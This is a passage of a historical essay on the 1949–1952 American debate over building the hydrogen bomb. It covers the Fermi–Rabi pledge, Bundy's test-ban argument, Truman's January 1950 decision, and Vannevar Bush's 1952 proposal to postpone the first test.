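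Bundy argued that a ban on tests would have suited both the Soviet and American governments. The Soviets would not accept intrusive inspection, and the Americans would not trust an agreement they could not check. A test ban would have met both conditions, because no country could know it had a Super without testing it, and other countries could detect a test from outside.

Bundy admitted that his version had "hindsight in its details, but not in its essence". A reviewer of his later book in The New York Review of Books accepted this and described Fermi and Rabi as seeking something close to a test ban, with the bomb to follow only if the effort failed. But Bundy's details changed the proposal considerably. Fermi and Rabi wanted nations to forswear developing and building the bomb, and mentioned a test only as the way to catch a violator, whereas Bundy made the test itself the violation. He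 allowed theoretical work, although they had called even the knowledge of how to build the weapon a danger to humanity. He also replaced their appeal to all nations with an agreement between two governments and left out the President's public condemnation of the weapon.

By 1982 Bundy had seen the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests last almost twenty years without inspection. He conceded that the connection between testing, detection and Soviet secrecy was not at all clear in 1949, but he thought one more discussion might have turned the minority annex into a proposal for a test ban. That is plausible, because asking Fermi and Rabi which part of their pledge an outsider could check would soon have pointed them to testing. It is less certain that they would have given up the rest of the pledge to get a test ban.

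Bundy also insisted that the time to seek a test ban was before the first test, because a ban could keep hydrogen bombs out of the world only if it took effect before anyone had made one work. He knew of one man who later acted on this reasoning, Vannevar Bush in 1952.

### What a ban would have covered

The pledge would have restricted laboratory work much more than the test ban would have. Under Bundy's version of the test ban, theorists at Los Alamos could have continued their work and even hired more staff, which would have given Teller and Lawrence part of what they wanted. Under the pledge, any work that amounted to development had to stop. Fermi and Rabi did not say whether the calculations that Los Alamos had been doing since 1943 counted as development.

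Boosted fission bombs are a harder case. A booster burns some deuterium and tritium, so a ban on all thermonuclear reactions would forbid testing one in the open air. Yet Fermi and Rabi had joined the rest of the committee in strongly favouring the booster programme, so they cannot have meant their pledge to cover it. The tests that York describes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* show how much would have depended on the wording:

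| Test | What the device was | Ban on all thermonuclear reactions | Ban on the Super only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item (US, 1951) | A boosted fission bomb | Forbidden | Allowed |
| George (US, 1951) | An experiment to show that a thermonuclear reaction could run under ideal conditions | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Mike (US, November 1952) | A small fission explosion igniting a very large fusion one; 10 megatons | Forbidden | Forbidden |
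| King (US, November 1952) | A very large all-fission bomb; 500 kilotons | Allowed | Allowed |
| Soviet test of August 1953 | A large fission charge burning a fairly small amount of thermonuclear fuel; a few hundred kilotons | Forbidden | Unclear |

(A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton that of a million.)

The broad ban would have been easier to interpret but would have denied the United States a weapon that the whole committee wanted. The narrow one would have allowed a good deal of thermonuclear research. Teller compared George to a pilot plant and said that without such a test nobody could have had the confidence to proceed. During the final calculations for George, he and Ulam found the design that made Mike possible. York thought that even work on boosters alone would very probably have led to the same ideas, though perhaps years later.

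Negotiators might have tried to avoid the problem by limiting the size of explosions. A one-megaton limit would have banned Mike and allowed everything else in the table. It would have addressed the committee's main fear, bombs of unlimited power, but it would not have separated fusion from fission, since the fission bomb King was probably larger than the partly thermonuclear Soviet bomb.

A country that designed a Super, made the tritium and assembled the device without firing it would break the pledge, though probably nobody outside the country would know, but it would not violate Bundy's test ban. The device would be of doubtful military use, because the committee expected that a workable model might take many tests. Even a successful test would not have produced a practical weapon at once. Mike used liquid deuterium, which is hard to handle, and the United States did not test Bravo, a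 version that engineers could readily adapt for aircraft, until March 1954. Having a device ready would still save the country time if the agreement later collapsed.

### Remote detection and the head start

The pledge would have depended on the kind of detection that had just revealed the Soviet atomic test. Galison and Bernstein write that the pledge would have relied on seismic as well as atmospheric methods. The annex mentions only "available physical means", and the method proven by that autumn was detecting radioactive debris.

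Recent experience gave little reason to think that the United States could spot an "advanced stage of development" before a test, if that is what Fermi and Rabi believed. The first Soviet bomb had come years before the CIA expected it, and Manley told his colleagues at Los Alamos on 13 October that they knew almost nothing about Soviet efforts. Neither theoretical work nor an assembled but untested device would release debris that could be detected in the air over the Pacific.

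A successful test of the Super would have been hard to miss, because the bomb would have been at least 100 times as powerful as an ordinary atomic bomb, but a failed test might have escaped notice. If the deuterium did not ignite, the explosion would be mostly fission, which the ban allowed. A government could therefore have made several unsuccessful attempts under cover of its ordinary atomic tests. In 1949, nobody had debris from a thermonuclear explosion to compare with a doubtful sample. York was confident that, even if the United States had forgone the Super, it would have known immediately that the Soviet test of August 1953 was partly thermonuclear. But he assumed that the Americans would have kept testing boosters, which would have given their analysts some practice. Paul Nitze, who succeeded Kennan as chief policy planner, later had his own doubts about monitoring.

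Moscow would also have needed a way to check on the Americans. If each side had policed the ban from its own territory, Moscow would have had to rely on a method it had just learned the Americans had.

Even if detection worked perfectly, other countries would learn of a violation only after the violator had a working device. Karl Compton, who chaired the Pentagon's Research and Development Board, wrote to Truman on 9 November that the Soviets could not be trusted and that holding back without inspection was foolish. Teller had told Los Alamos in October that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless."

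How serious this was depends on how much work the agreement allowed. After a first test a country still has to turn its device into a stock of bombs, which York put at typically several years. If both sides took equally long over that stage, then:

violator's lead = time the other side still needs to reach its own first test

Going by the committee's estimate, the Soviet Union might have gained a lead of about five years if the United States had stopped all work in 1949 and started again only on detecting a Soviet test. If American scientists had kept working and prepared a device, the lead might have been a few months. The other side would also have learned from the violator's test that a Super was possible, and might have found clues to the design in the debris. York thought that debris from the Mike test may have given the Soviet Union such clues.

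Bundy's test ban is therefore a better answer to Teller than the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed, which would have left the country that kept its word furthest behind. The ban's drawback is that both countries would have kept their design teams, perhaps a nearly finished bomb, and people who badly wanted to know whether it worked.

### Conditional and unconditional renunciation as offers

Under the unconditional promise, the United States would forgo the Super whatever the Soviet Union did, so if the Soviet Union built the weapon, only the Soviet Union would have it. The promise would remove fear of an American weapon as a reason to build one, but it would give a government that saw any advantage in being the sole owner a strong reason to go ahead.

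A conditional promise removes the prospect of lasting sole ownership, provided that the other side detects cheating and responds. Let *N* be the value to Soviet planners of a world in which neither side has the Super, *S* the value of having it alone, and *B* the value of both having it. Let *h* be the share of the period they care about for which a violator would stay ahead. They then have reason to hold back if:

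- under an unconditional American promise, *N* > *S*
- under a conditional one, *N* > *hS* + (1 − *h*)*B*

If *S* is 10, *N* is 6 and *B* is 2, all invented values, the unconditional promise fails because 6 is less than 10. The conditional promise works as long as *h* is below one half. A long head start makes the two offers more alike, which is another reason it mattered how much preparation the agreement allowed.

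Neither offer works if the rival would rather both sides had the weapon than neither. Lawrence and Alvarez suspected something like this, telling McMahon in October that the Soviet Union would struggle to match American production of ordinary atomic bombs and so had a strong incentive to build the Super first. The committee recommended making more atomic bombs in the same report, so the pledge would have asked Moscow to give up a possible shortcut while the United States enlarged its lead in ordinary atomic bombs.

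The unconditional promise has the advantage of needing no negotiation or agreed definition of a thermonuclear test, and an ambiguous dust sample cannot end it. Its great weakness is that the rival may build the weapon anyway. Bundy thought that any American president who had unilaterally renounced the weapon would have suffered the heaviest political damage if the Soviet Union had then seemed to achieve a breakthrough. A president who had made a conditional offer could at least have pointed to the Soviet refusal and changed course.

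That option to go ahead also makes the offer easier to distrust. Rabi valued the gesture partly because it would improve the American position if the country built the bomb, and Soviet officials could have suspected that this was its only purpose. The United States would also have lost time if it had suspended work during long negotiations while Soviet scientists continued theirs.

Americans could support the conditional offer while wanting both the bomb and an agreement. In a poll taken around the time of Truman's announcement in January 1950, 73 per cent supported building the weapon and 18 per cent opposed it, yet about half preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union before deciding.

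McMahon wanted to build the weapon first and offer to renounce it afterwards. He told Truman that owning the Super would not harm the country's moral position so long as the United States offered to give it up in exchange for a just and enforceable system of control, and that whoever rejected the offer would be in the wrong. Rabi expected much the same moral benefit from making the offer first. The two approaches would have required different verification. Once hydrogen bombs existed, a country that promised to give them up could hide some, and only inspectors on its territory would have much chance of finding them. Before the first test there were none to hide, so air filters outside the country might have been enough to detect a violation.

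## Why Truman went ahead in January 1950

Lilienthal liked the committee's report, but he doubted that renouncing the Super would satisfy the people who wanted an answer to the Soviet bomb. On 1 November he told Acheson that he hoped to tie the renunciation to a broad statement of national policy, which only Acheson or Truman could make. Two days later he sketched a statement that included more tactical atomic weapons and a "Plan for World Survival" to control weapons of mass destruction. He still had to find out what the other commissioners thought.

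### A divided Commission

The commissioners met that afternoon, 3 November. According to the Department of Energy's history, Lilienthal proposed outright renunciation and Smyth largely agreed, while Pike was undecided. Strauss pointed out that the AEC did not know whether the military wanted the weapon. He also thought it inconsistent to seek more powerful fission bombs while rejecting the Super. Dean surprised Lilienthal by opposing any public renunciation. Dean thought it would upset Americans and Western Europeans without impressing the Kremlin.

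On 7 November Lilienthal brought Oppenheimer, Conant, Rabi, Fermi and Smith back to Washington to talk to the commissioners. The meeting went badly. Lilienthal asked questions and steered away from conclusions, Smyth found the discussion no clearer than the report, and Dean came to feel the scientists were there to win him over. Earlier that day Lilienthal, the Super's most senior opponent, had given Truman his resignation after nineteen years in government. Truman hoped he would stay until there was a successor.

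The commissioners sent Truman their divided advice on 9 November, in the memorandum published as *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (Lilienthal, 1949). They agreed with the General Advisory Committee that the Super had a better than even chance of working, and they thought it would take at least three years to develop. They also thought that the Soviet Union could probably build one in about the same time, and that the United States could probably detect the first Soviet test. Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth recommended against development "at this time". Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow through secret diplomatic channels about controlling weapons of mass destruction. If that failed, or seemed unlikely to work soon, they would go ahead with development, provided the Pentagon agreed.

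The commissioners' opinions differed more than the three-to-two count suggests. Lilienthal argued that the Super would add nothing to American strength and would encourage the public's belief that atomic weapons offered cheap security. Smyth wanted Truman to announce a decision against the Super while offering new talks on atomic control. He thought such a decision would be easier to reverse than a full-speed programme, but he would not say what might reverse it, because he did not want the talks held under the threat of the bomb. Dean wanted to tell the Kremlin that the United States would rather not develop such a weapon and to propose immediate talks. If the Soviets refused, Washington would publish an account of its efforts. So three of the five commissioners, including the two who leaned towards building the bomb, wanted to try Moscow again, but they disagreed about whether to renounce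 the Super first.

### The case for building it

Strauss was in California when his colleagues finished the memorandum, and he drafted his own letter to Truman in a Beverly Hills hotel. McMahon, who had told Teller a few days earlier that the General Advisory Committee's report made him sick, visited Strauss there on his way to the AEC's western plants. Both men sent Truman long letters before the end of the month.

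McMahon's letter of 21 November, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, ran to about 5,000 words, and Borden helped him write it. His most original argument concerned surprise attack. An attacker who dropped half a dozen Supers on the enemy's largest industrial areas would free hundreds of fission bombs to hit air and sea bases at the same time, leaving the victim far less to retaliate with. This seriously challenged the General Advisory Committee's claim that atomic bombs were enough for reprisal, since neither annex considered whether the bombers would survive. But the argument also shows why the weapon would frighten any country facing it, including a Soviet Union watching an American programme.

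McMahon also answered the objection that the Super had too few targets. He accepted that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, but added fleets, troops, oil fields and groups of airfields to the list of targets. A Super could miss by ten miles and still destroy its target, whereas a fission bomb usually had to explode within a mile. He estimated that development would cost $200 million to $300 million and thought intensive work might succeed by early 1952.

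He also accused the weapon's opponents of reversing their logic. The AEC's existing programme had called for a Super by about 1958, and nobody in authority had protested. Now that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, the same people wanted to delay or stop the work. He wrote, "If we let Russia get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

Strauss wrote on 25 November that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy. He did not expect "a government of atheists" to give up the weapon on moral grounds, and he suspected that the Soviet effort might have begun years earlier and be well along. He argued that the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation, and that if Washington later changed its mind, the reversal might look like a sign of hostile intent at a delicate moment. This was a good reply to Smyth, who had treated a decision against the weapon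 as easy to undo. Strauss also corrected the AEC's warning about fallout. The commissioners had told Truman that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but later studies put the number at many hundreds.

Strauss's letter left out the secret approach to Moscow that he and Dean had recommended on 9 November. He still wanted the State Department's advice on the diplomatic consequences, but he now recommended proceeding at the highest priority.

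In a memorandum to Johnson on 23 November, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that Soviet possession of the weapon without American possession "would be intolerable", and that a unilateral American decision not to develop it would not stop others from doing so. They wanted to know whether a thermonuclear explosion was feasible, because defence planning depended on the answer. A feasible weapon might deter war and would give commanders more flexibility if war came. They judged that these considerations decisively outweighed any moral objection, but they did not ask for a crash programme. In January they sent Johnson a fuller paper, which he passed straight to Truman.

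The strength of the Chiefs' argument is easiest to see if the possible outcomes are set side by side:

| | The Soviet Union builds the Super | The Soviet Union does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States builds it** | Both have it | Only the United States has it |
| **The United States abstains** | Only the Soviet Union has it | Neither has it |

If the Soviet decision does not depend on the American one, American abstention cannot prevent a Soviet hydrogen bomb. It can only determine whether the United States pursues one too, and the Chiefs called it intolerable for the Soviets alone to have the weapon. A President who accepted both premises had no reason to abstain. He did not need to think the Super especially useful or be sure that it would work. Even a modest chance that Soviet scientists would succeed was reason to go ahead, if a Soviet monopoly would be bad enough. York recalled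 in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advocates went further, equating abstention with second-class status and possibly with surrender.

The committee's majority had rejected the premise that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable. Fermi and Rabi had proposed an agreement that might move both countries to the right-hand column of the table. The Chiefs did not address such an agreement in their memorandum, because they wrote only of a "unilateral" decision not to build. Of those who pressed for the weapon that November, only McMahon argued against a mutual pledge.

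### From the committee of three to the seven-minute meeting

On 19 November Truman asked Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him. Bundy, in The New York Review of Books, recounts that their first meeting was so stormy that Acheson decided to negotiate with Johnson and Lilienthal separately. Staff work was slow. The AEC's representatives mainly wanted to know what the military would do with the weapon, and the Pentagon's representatives would not answer until their superiors had agreed on a position.

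Meanwhile the secret was getting out. A senator had mentioned the Super on television on 1 November, and a newspaper picked it up nearly three weeks later. In mid-January the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop and then James Reston of The New York Times wrote about it in some depth. Truman, who was furious with the Alsops, wanted to decide before a public debate forced him to. By 19 January he had concluded that the Joint Chiefs' position "made good sense", and he let Acheson know he hoped for an early report.

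Acheson had a draft prepared that recommended going ahead promptly. To satisfy Johnson, he removed a paragraph that explicitly deferred the decision on development. To satisfy Lilienthal, he added a general review of military and diplomatic policy. On 31 January the three men met for the second and last time, then took two pages of recommendations straight to Truman.

Lilienthal began to explain his misgivings, but Truman cut him short. According to Arneson, who Bundy thinks probably heard the story from Acheson almost immediately afterwards, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded. "In that case," Truman said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead." The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

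Truman learned nothing new when his advisers nodded that the Soviet Union could build a Super. All five commissioners had written in November that it probably could, and three of them had still advised against an American one. Lilienthal had argued that a Super would not do significantly more damage to the Soviet Union than atomic bombs could. Smyth doubted that it would give the United States a military advantage even if the Soviets had their own. The answer to Truman's question could settle the matter only for someone who already agreed with the Chiefs about a Soviet monopoly. The question also did not address whether the Soviet Union would hold back under an agreement.

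Fuchs confessed four days before the meeting, too late to affect the decision because Truman had already made up his mind. Bundy thinks the confession would have mattered much more if the President had been leaning against going ahead.

Truman's formal order was cautious. His letter to Lilienthal, catalogued as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (Truman, 1950), told the AEC to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible. The AEC and the Defense Department would jointly set the scale and pace of the work. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), he announced only that the AEC would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The New York Times headline, "TRUMAN ORDERS HYDROGEN BOMB BUILT",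 went further than either document, but it soon proved accurate. In early March Truman issued a further secret order for an all-out effort.

### Acheson's moratorium and the other offers

Between late October and late January, officials and advisers suggested at least five ways of approaching the Soviet Union:

| Who suggested it | What they wanted to offer | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi and Rabi | A pledge by all nations not to develop the Super | Truman received it in writing |
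| Acheson | A halt of about two years, followed by a series of treaties | Discussed inside the State Department |
| Smyth | New talks on atomic control, after an American decision against the Super | Truman received it in writing |
| Dean and Strauss | Secret talks on controlling weapons of mass destruction, before a decision to build | Truman received it in writing |
| Kennan | A new, temporary scheme for prohibiting atomic weapons | Reached Acheson after Truman had decided |

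Acheson's position is the most surprising, given how scornfully he later dismissed disarmament by example. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff, Department of State* (1949) record a long discussion on the afternoon of 3 November, while the AEC was also meeting. Kennan worried that building the Super without offering the Russians an alternative would be like pushing them against a closed door and demanding that they go through it.

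Acheson responded by proposing that the two governments begin with "a two-year vacation" from developing the hydrogen bomb, to create some confidence. They would then draft treaties one at a time on atomic bombs, conventional forces, Germany, Japan and subversion, setting each aside unfinished and considering the whole set at the end. Each country might admit four observers from the other. If even that caused trouble, Acheson would do without inspection, reasoning that the Russians could not develop the weapon in two years and the Americans did not want to.

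By the end of the meeting he was suggesting a moratorium of 18 to 24 months, "bilateral if possible, unilateral if necessary", during which the United States would seek agreement, strengthen its economy and prepare the public. If no agreement was in sight at the end, it would go ahead with both the Super and more atomic bombs.

The time limit made the moratorium much less risky than the majority's proposal never to build the bomb. It relied on the difficulty of the work rather than on Soviet honesty, and the AEC's estimate that a bomb would take at least three years suggested that a two-year pause would be fairly safe. But the AEC was counting from the start of a programme. If the Soviet Union had begun years before, as Strauss suspected, the moratorium might have ended with a Soviet test. The staff agreed only that they had to assume the Soviets were already working on the weapon. Nitze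 thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who claimed that the weapon would bring no advantage in power, and Acheson asked for more study of whether the United States would suffer if only the Russians had it.

There is no sign that Acheson took the moratorium to Truman. Forty years later, in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Arneson and Johnson, 1989), Arneson recalled that he, Acheson, Nitze and the legal adviser Adrian Fisher had all thought there was no real choice, though Acheson had been the most flexible of the four. The minutes suggest that in early November Acheson was further from that conclusion than Arneson remembered. They also qualify Bundy's claim that nothing like a test ban came to the attention of Truman "or even of Acheson". Acheson's plan differed from a test ban in being temporary and covering all development, but he had thought of a mutual pause without inspectors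 on his own.

The Fermi–Rabi proposal reached the President, but the AEC's memorandum presented it poorly. The commissioners summarized it in one sentence, writing that two members of the General Advisory Committee wanted Truman to forgo the Super only if Soviet Russia pledged to do the same. They did not explain there how anyone would check the pledge. The full annex came at the back, after the commissioners' own statements.

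Truman then received a rebuttal from McMahon, who called the idea "a mere paper pledge" and pointed out that the United States had insisted on strict safeguards since 1946. McMahon wrote that a country could secretly make the one fission bomb needed to ignite a Super and produce the tritium in dozens of small reactors that inspectors would struggle to find. He conceded that the blast of a full test would be detectable, but he had heard that deuterium and tritium would not register on distant instruments. In any case, he saw little use in learning that the Russians nearly had the weapon if the United States was too far behind to catch up.

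McMahon's argument about instruments was weaker than it sounded, because any Super would need a fission bomb to set it off and American aircraft could already collect fission debris. Nobody answered his much stronger argument about falling behind.

As a broader alternative, Kennan wanted the government to reconsider international control and its readiness to use nuclear weapons first. According to *Containing the Atom*, an article about Nitze, Kennan believed that a country that relied on such weapons would find it almost impossible not to use them. A policy of no first use, as it later became known, would have limited the Super to retaliation and removed some of the military's reasons for wanting it, but it would not have stopped its development.

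In his *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs* (Hickerson, 1950), John Hickerson objected to a draft of Kennan's paper. The draft's main proposal drew on a "suppression formula" that Arthur Squires and Cuthbert Daniel had published in 1947. Hickerson noted that the Soviet government had known of the formula for more than two years without commenting directly on it. He thought the proposed inspection was inadequate in places, yet no easier for Moscow to accept than the inspection it had already refused. He would not give up atomic bombs unless the Soviet Union cut its army. He wanted to keep the existing position until the Joint Chiefs had given their advice, and asked why the United States always had to make the next proposal.

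Kennan finished his paper on 20 January, the day after Truman told Acheson that he wanted an early report. Bundy found that the paper did not go to Acheson until Truman had made up his mind. After the announcement, Bethe and eleven other physicists publicly called for a promise not to use the hydrogen bomb first. In early 1950 even Nitze thought the State Department should probably press for such a promise, but nobody ever proposed it to Truman.

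Lilienthal had wanted a review of the country's whole military and diplomatic policy before any decision on the Super. The review went ahead, but on Acheson's recommendation it accompanied the order to proceed, so it could no longer delay the decision. The National Security Council had already ordered a broad assessment of American commitments and military power on 5 January, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. The resulting study, *National Security Council Paper 68 (NSC-68)* (Nitze, 1950), emerged in April. Lilienthal had hoped to reduce the country's reliance on weapons of mass destruction, but NSC-68 recommended a massive political, economic and military build-up against the Soviet Union, including work on the hydrogen bomb.

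### Why nobody pressed for an agreement

Despite the many proposals to renounce the hydrogen bomb, Truman never had to consider one seriously. Bundy blames much of this on secrecy. Kennan, who was supposed to advise on policy, never knew how many atomic bombs the country had, which made it hard for him to judge whether it needed a bigger one. The members of the General Advisory Committee kept quiet about their report as instructed, and Rabi later regretted that they had left the lobbying to the bomb's supporters. His regret suggests that secrecy was only part of the problem. Teller was bound by the same rules, but he went to see McMahon on 2 November even though Manley had suggested that he stay away.

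Truman also chose how long to keep the secret. The AEC had advised him that public discussion was unavoidable and desirable. McMahon wanted him to tell the United Nations about the weapon, hoping that world opinion would push the Kremlin to accept international control. Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the government could and should keep its decisions about the weapon secret. A public debate would have let more physicists and diplomats work on the problem, though it might not have produced a test ban.

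Narrow staff work did more harm. Admiral Robert Dennison, Truman's naval aide, had suggested that the committee of three consult people such as Kennan, Oppenheimer, Conant and General Lauris Norstad of the Air Force. The men who did the work were less eminent and kept to the concerns of their own agencies, and Bundy suspects that somebody wanted a process that was easier to control. A ban checked by remote detection involved physics, intelligence and diplomacy, so no single agency covered it. The choice of people made a difference. State Department minutes show that in one afternoon, a few officials with no final recommendations to defend had discussed Soviet cheating, warning time and a pause without inspectors. Once the committee of three was at work, the department's staff waited to learn what conclusion Acheson wanted.

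There was also no lobby for an agreement, partly because the people who favoured approaching Moscow wanted different things. Fermi and Rabi wanted a public renunciation and proposed tying American policy to a particular Soviet act. Smyth did not want that tie, and Dean objected to a public renunciation. All four attended the meeting on 7 November, and a compromise was easy to imagine, such as a private offer to Moscow of a pledge that American aircraft could check, but there is no record that anyone suggested one. Conant, who had more influence than any of them on the committee's majority, showed no interest in bargaining with Stalin over the Super. In the State Department, Fisher warned that the legacy of the 1946 plans would hamper any different American proposal unless a group of elder statesmen put it forward.

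Bundy also cites personal enmity as a reason. Lilienthal believed that Strauss was a dangerous superpatriot and a dirty fighter, and did not look for a middle ground with him. This probably mattered inside the AEC, because Strauss had endorsed an approach to Moscow and Lilienthal, as chairman, might have held him to it had he been less weary. Enmity explains much less about Acheson, who was on good terms with both Oppenheimer and Lilienthal and still disagreed with them.

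These explanations help explain why nobody brought Truman a well-prepared offer. Distrust of Moscow and fear of Congress are better reasons to think he would have turned one down. By the end of 1949 officials took Soviet duplicity for granted. The Berlin blockade was recent, the Communists had won in China, and Truman and Acheson had more critics on the right than on the left. The commissioners had warned Truman in November that McMahon was planning a special meeting of the Joint Committee within weeks. Bundy found that McMahon also hinted, not very subtly, at a nasty reaction in Congress if he did not get a crash programme. Truman would have taken a real political risk by opening talks with Stalin in those conditions, even if he had kept the theorists at work in the meantime.

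McMahon's concern about hidden reactors was a good reason to distrust a promise never to build the bomb, but a much weaker reason to refuse a ban on testing it. Because nobody had separated the two ideas, the objection to the promise was enough to defeat both.

### Bundy's two verdicts

Bundy concluded that Truman made the right decision on the evidence he had. He accepted the Chiefs' two premises as the main considerations. He did not believe Strauss's claim that the country would have been at Moscow's mercy without the weapon, but he thought that renouncing it unilaterally was too politically risky.

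Bundy thought the issue as presented to Truman was "too simple and sharp". Truman was choosing between going ahead and giving up the weapon unilaterally, when he could also have offered Moscow a ban on tests. Bundy blamed both Truman and his advisers for this. He thought Truman had a duty to understand nuclear questions for himself, and that advisers seldom analyse such matters more searchingly than a President requires. He wanted to know why nobody had tried to get a ban, though he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted one or that it would have lasted.

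The political scientist Warner Schilling interpreted the decision differently in a 1961 article subtitled "How to Decide Without Actually Choosing". He saw the order of 31 January as a minimal step that let Truman's advisers agree while leaving the larger questions open. Truman's letter fits this interpretation well, since he asked only whether the weapon was feasible and left the scale of the work to others. But the step was minimal mainly in its wording. Acheson recognised that a demonstration of feasibility would very probably lead straight to production, he had removed the paragraph that reserved the decision on production, and the all-out order followed within six weeks.

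David Alan Rosenberg, writing in 1979, paid more attention to the military and its war plans than earlier accounts had, and the Chiefs' influence on Truman in January supports that emphasis. If Truman was mainly deciding whether to trust his generals on a military question, it is less surprising that he never asked about diplomacy. Barton Bernstein, Galison's co-author, thought Truman was very unlikely to have decided otherwise. As a prediction about Truman, this is hard to dispute, because he had settled on the Chiefs' view before he saw his committee's report.

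Bundy's complaint still stands, however, because Truman could have approached Moscow without rejecting the Chiefs' advice. The feasibility study he ordered would take years, and Dean had already given him a plan for secret talks that required no renunciation, so he could have ordered the study and contacted Moscow in the same week. As far as Bundy could discover, no representative of either government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

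## Vannevar Bush and the 1952 plan to postpone the first test

In the spring of 1952, Vannevar Bush suggested offering the Soviet Union a kind of agreement that nobody had proposed to Truman in 1950. The political climate had not improved. American and Chinese troops had been fighting in Korea since late 1950, and truce talks had stalled over what to do with Chinese prisoners who refused to go home. Los Alamos now had a hydrogen bomb design that would probably work and a date to test it.

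### The new design and the old opponents

Calculations in 1950 suggested that the Super, the design the General Advisory Committee had debated, would need far more tritium than Teller had hoped, and that even then the deuterium might not keep burning. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found that they could solve this by using energy from the fission bomb to compress the fuel before igniting it. If the fuel was compressed enough, it could burn before it lost its heat.

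In a memorandum quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Bethe described how Los Alamos chose the test date. In September 1951, when the first calculations had shown promise, the laboratory proposed a full-scale test in November 1952, while Teller demanded one four to six months earlier. Bethe was writing partly to correct a widespread belief that the programme had gone more slowly than it could have, and the idea that Soviet scientists might have reached a usable weapon simply by developing what Fuchs had told them in 1946. If he was right about Fuchs's information, Soviet scientists would have to find the new design themselves, and the United States had some time to spare.

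The planned device would weigh about 80 tons, far too much for a weapon. Officials expected the first hydrogen bombs to enter the stockpile about 18 months after a successful test. But in June 1952 the Joint Chiefs stated a formal requirement for thermonuclear weapons of a megaton or more.

Oppenheimer told the security board in 1954 that he could not imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known what it learned by early 1951. When you see something "technically sweet", he said, you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. He did not say that the committee would have recommended the bomb. The new design removed some practical objections, such as the reactor time that DuBridge had counted against the Super, because it needed little tritium, but it did not answer the majority's moral objection.

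The remark is a poor guide to what Oppenheimer did next. In 1952, when the design he later called sweet was already available, he helped lead an effort to postpone its test. He made the remark while defending himself against the charge of having opposed the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to stress objections that had since lapsed.

Bush had fewer allies by 1952. Lilienthal had left the government, other opponents had come to support the weapon, and Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge all left the General Advisory Committee that summer. Those who still objected could no longer hope that the bomb would prove impossible, so they concentrated on postponing the first test.

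### The Panel of Consultants

On 28 April 1952 the State Department announced a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, which Acheson had commissioned to advise on American policy, particularly in the new United Nations Disarmament Commission. It had five members:

| Member | Position in 1952 |
|---|---|
| J. Robert Oppenheimer (chairman) | Director of the Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton |
| Vannevar Bush | President of the Carnegie Institution of Washington |
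| John Dickey | President of Dartmouth College |
| Allen Dulles | Deputy director of the CIA |
| Joseph Johnson | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |

Bundy, then a young Harvard professor, became the Panel's executive secretary. Thirty years later, in The New York Review of Books, he singled out Bush for acting on the case for a test ban. He was being modest, since the Panel he served had put much the same case in writing.

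Bush had worried about a hydrogen bomb race for longer than almost anyone. Galison and Bernstein found that he and Conant were already thinking about one in 1944, and hoped the prospect of such a weapon might persuade Roosevelt and his Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, to consider international control. In May 1945 Conant wrote to Bush that the government should give equal priority to research on the "super-duper" and to an international armament commission, and that it had five to ten years to do both. As chairman of the 1949 panel on the Soviet bomb debris, Bush also knew firsthand that the United States could detect a test from outside the country conducting it.

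### The suggestion of 6 May

The Panel and State Department officials met on the morning of 6 May and spent most of the meeting on the American proposals at the United Nations, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). Under these proposals, countries would disclose their forces in five stages, with verification, and accept limits based largely on population. Bush thought population was a strange basis for the limits. Oppenheimer said one American working paper would inspire no enthusiasm but was apparently the best anyone could do.

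Officials expected little from the talks. They had agreed that the fighting in Korea must stop before any disarmament could begin. Nitze thought the Soviets valued the Disarmament Commission as a platform for propaganda and did not want progress there. When Johnson asked about a "standstill", in which both sides would stop building up their forces, Nitze replied that defining the terms would be extremely difficult, since negotiators would have to settle what counted as parity in replacements, training and much else.

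Dulles then proposed testing the Soviets' sincerity by having each side open a single factory or arms installation to a neutral UN commission. Bush followed with a test case that needed no inspection. The United States would tell the Soviets that it would not test an "H" bomb if they gave an assurance that they would not test one either. The Americans could then see from outside Soviet territory whether the Soviets kept their word. Bush stressed that he meant this only as an "illustration" of the sort of arrangement officials might devise, not as a firm proposal.

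Bush's idea avoided most of the difficulties Nitze saw in a standstill. The two sides would not have had to count divisions or compare training, because the agreement would have covered a single event, the first test of a hydrogen bomb, which neither side had yet carried out. The agreement would still have had to deal with boosters, but the minutes do not record anyone raising that problem.

The arrangement could, however, prove only Soviet bad faith. A Soviet hydrogen explosion would show that the promise was worthless, but continued silence would show very little until Soviet scientists had a device ready to test, because until then they would give up nothing by keeping the promise. American officials could not tell from outside when that point had come, so they would not have known when to start taking reassurance from Soviet restraint. A Soviet refusal would have been more informative,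 and perhaps useful too, since Bush had remarked earlier in the meeting that Communist rejection of American plans for atomic control had strengthened American public support for the atomic programme.

Dulles added a third suggestion, that each side might invite the other to watch its next atomic test. Those at the meeting agreed that all three suggestions deserved careful consideration, though John Ferguson of the Policy Planning Staff had doubts about Bush's because it set aside the American insistence on inspection. During May the Panel's members decided to prepare a case for postponing the test.

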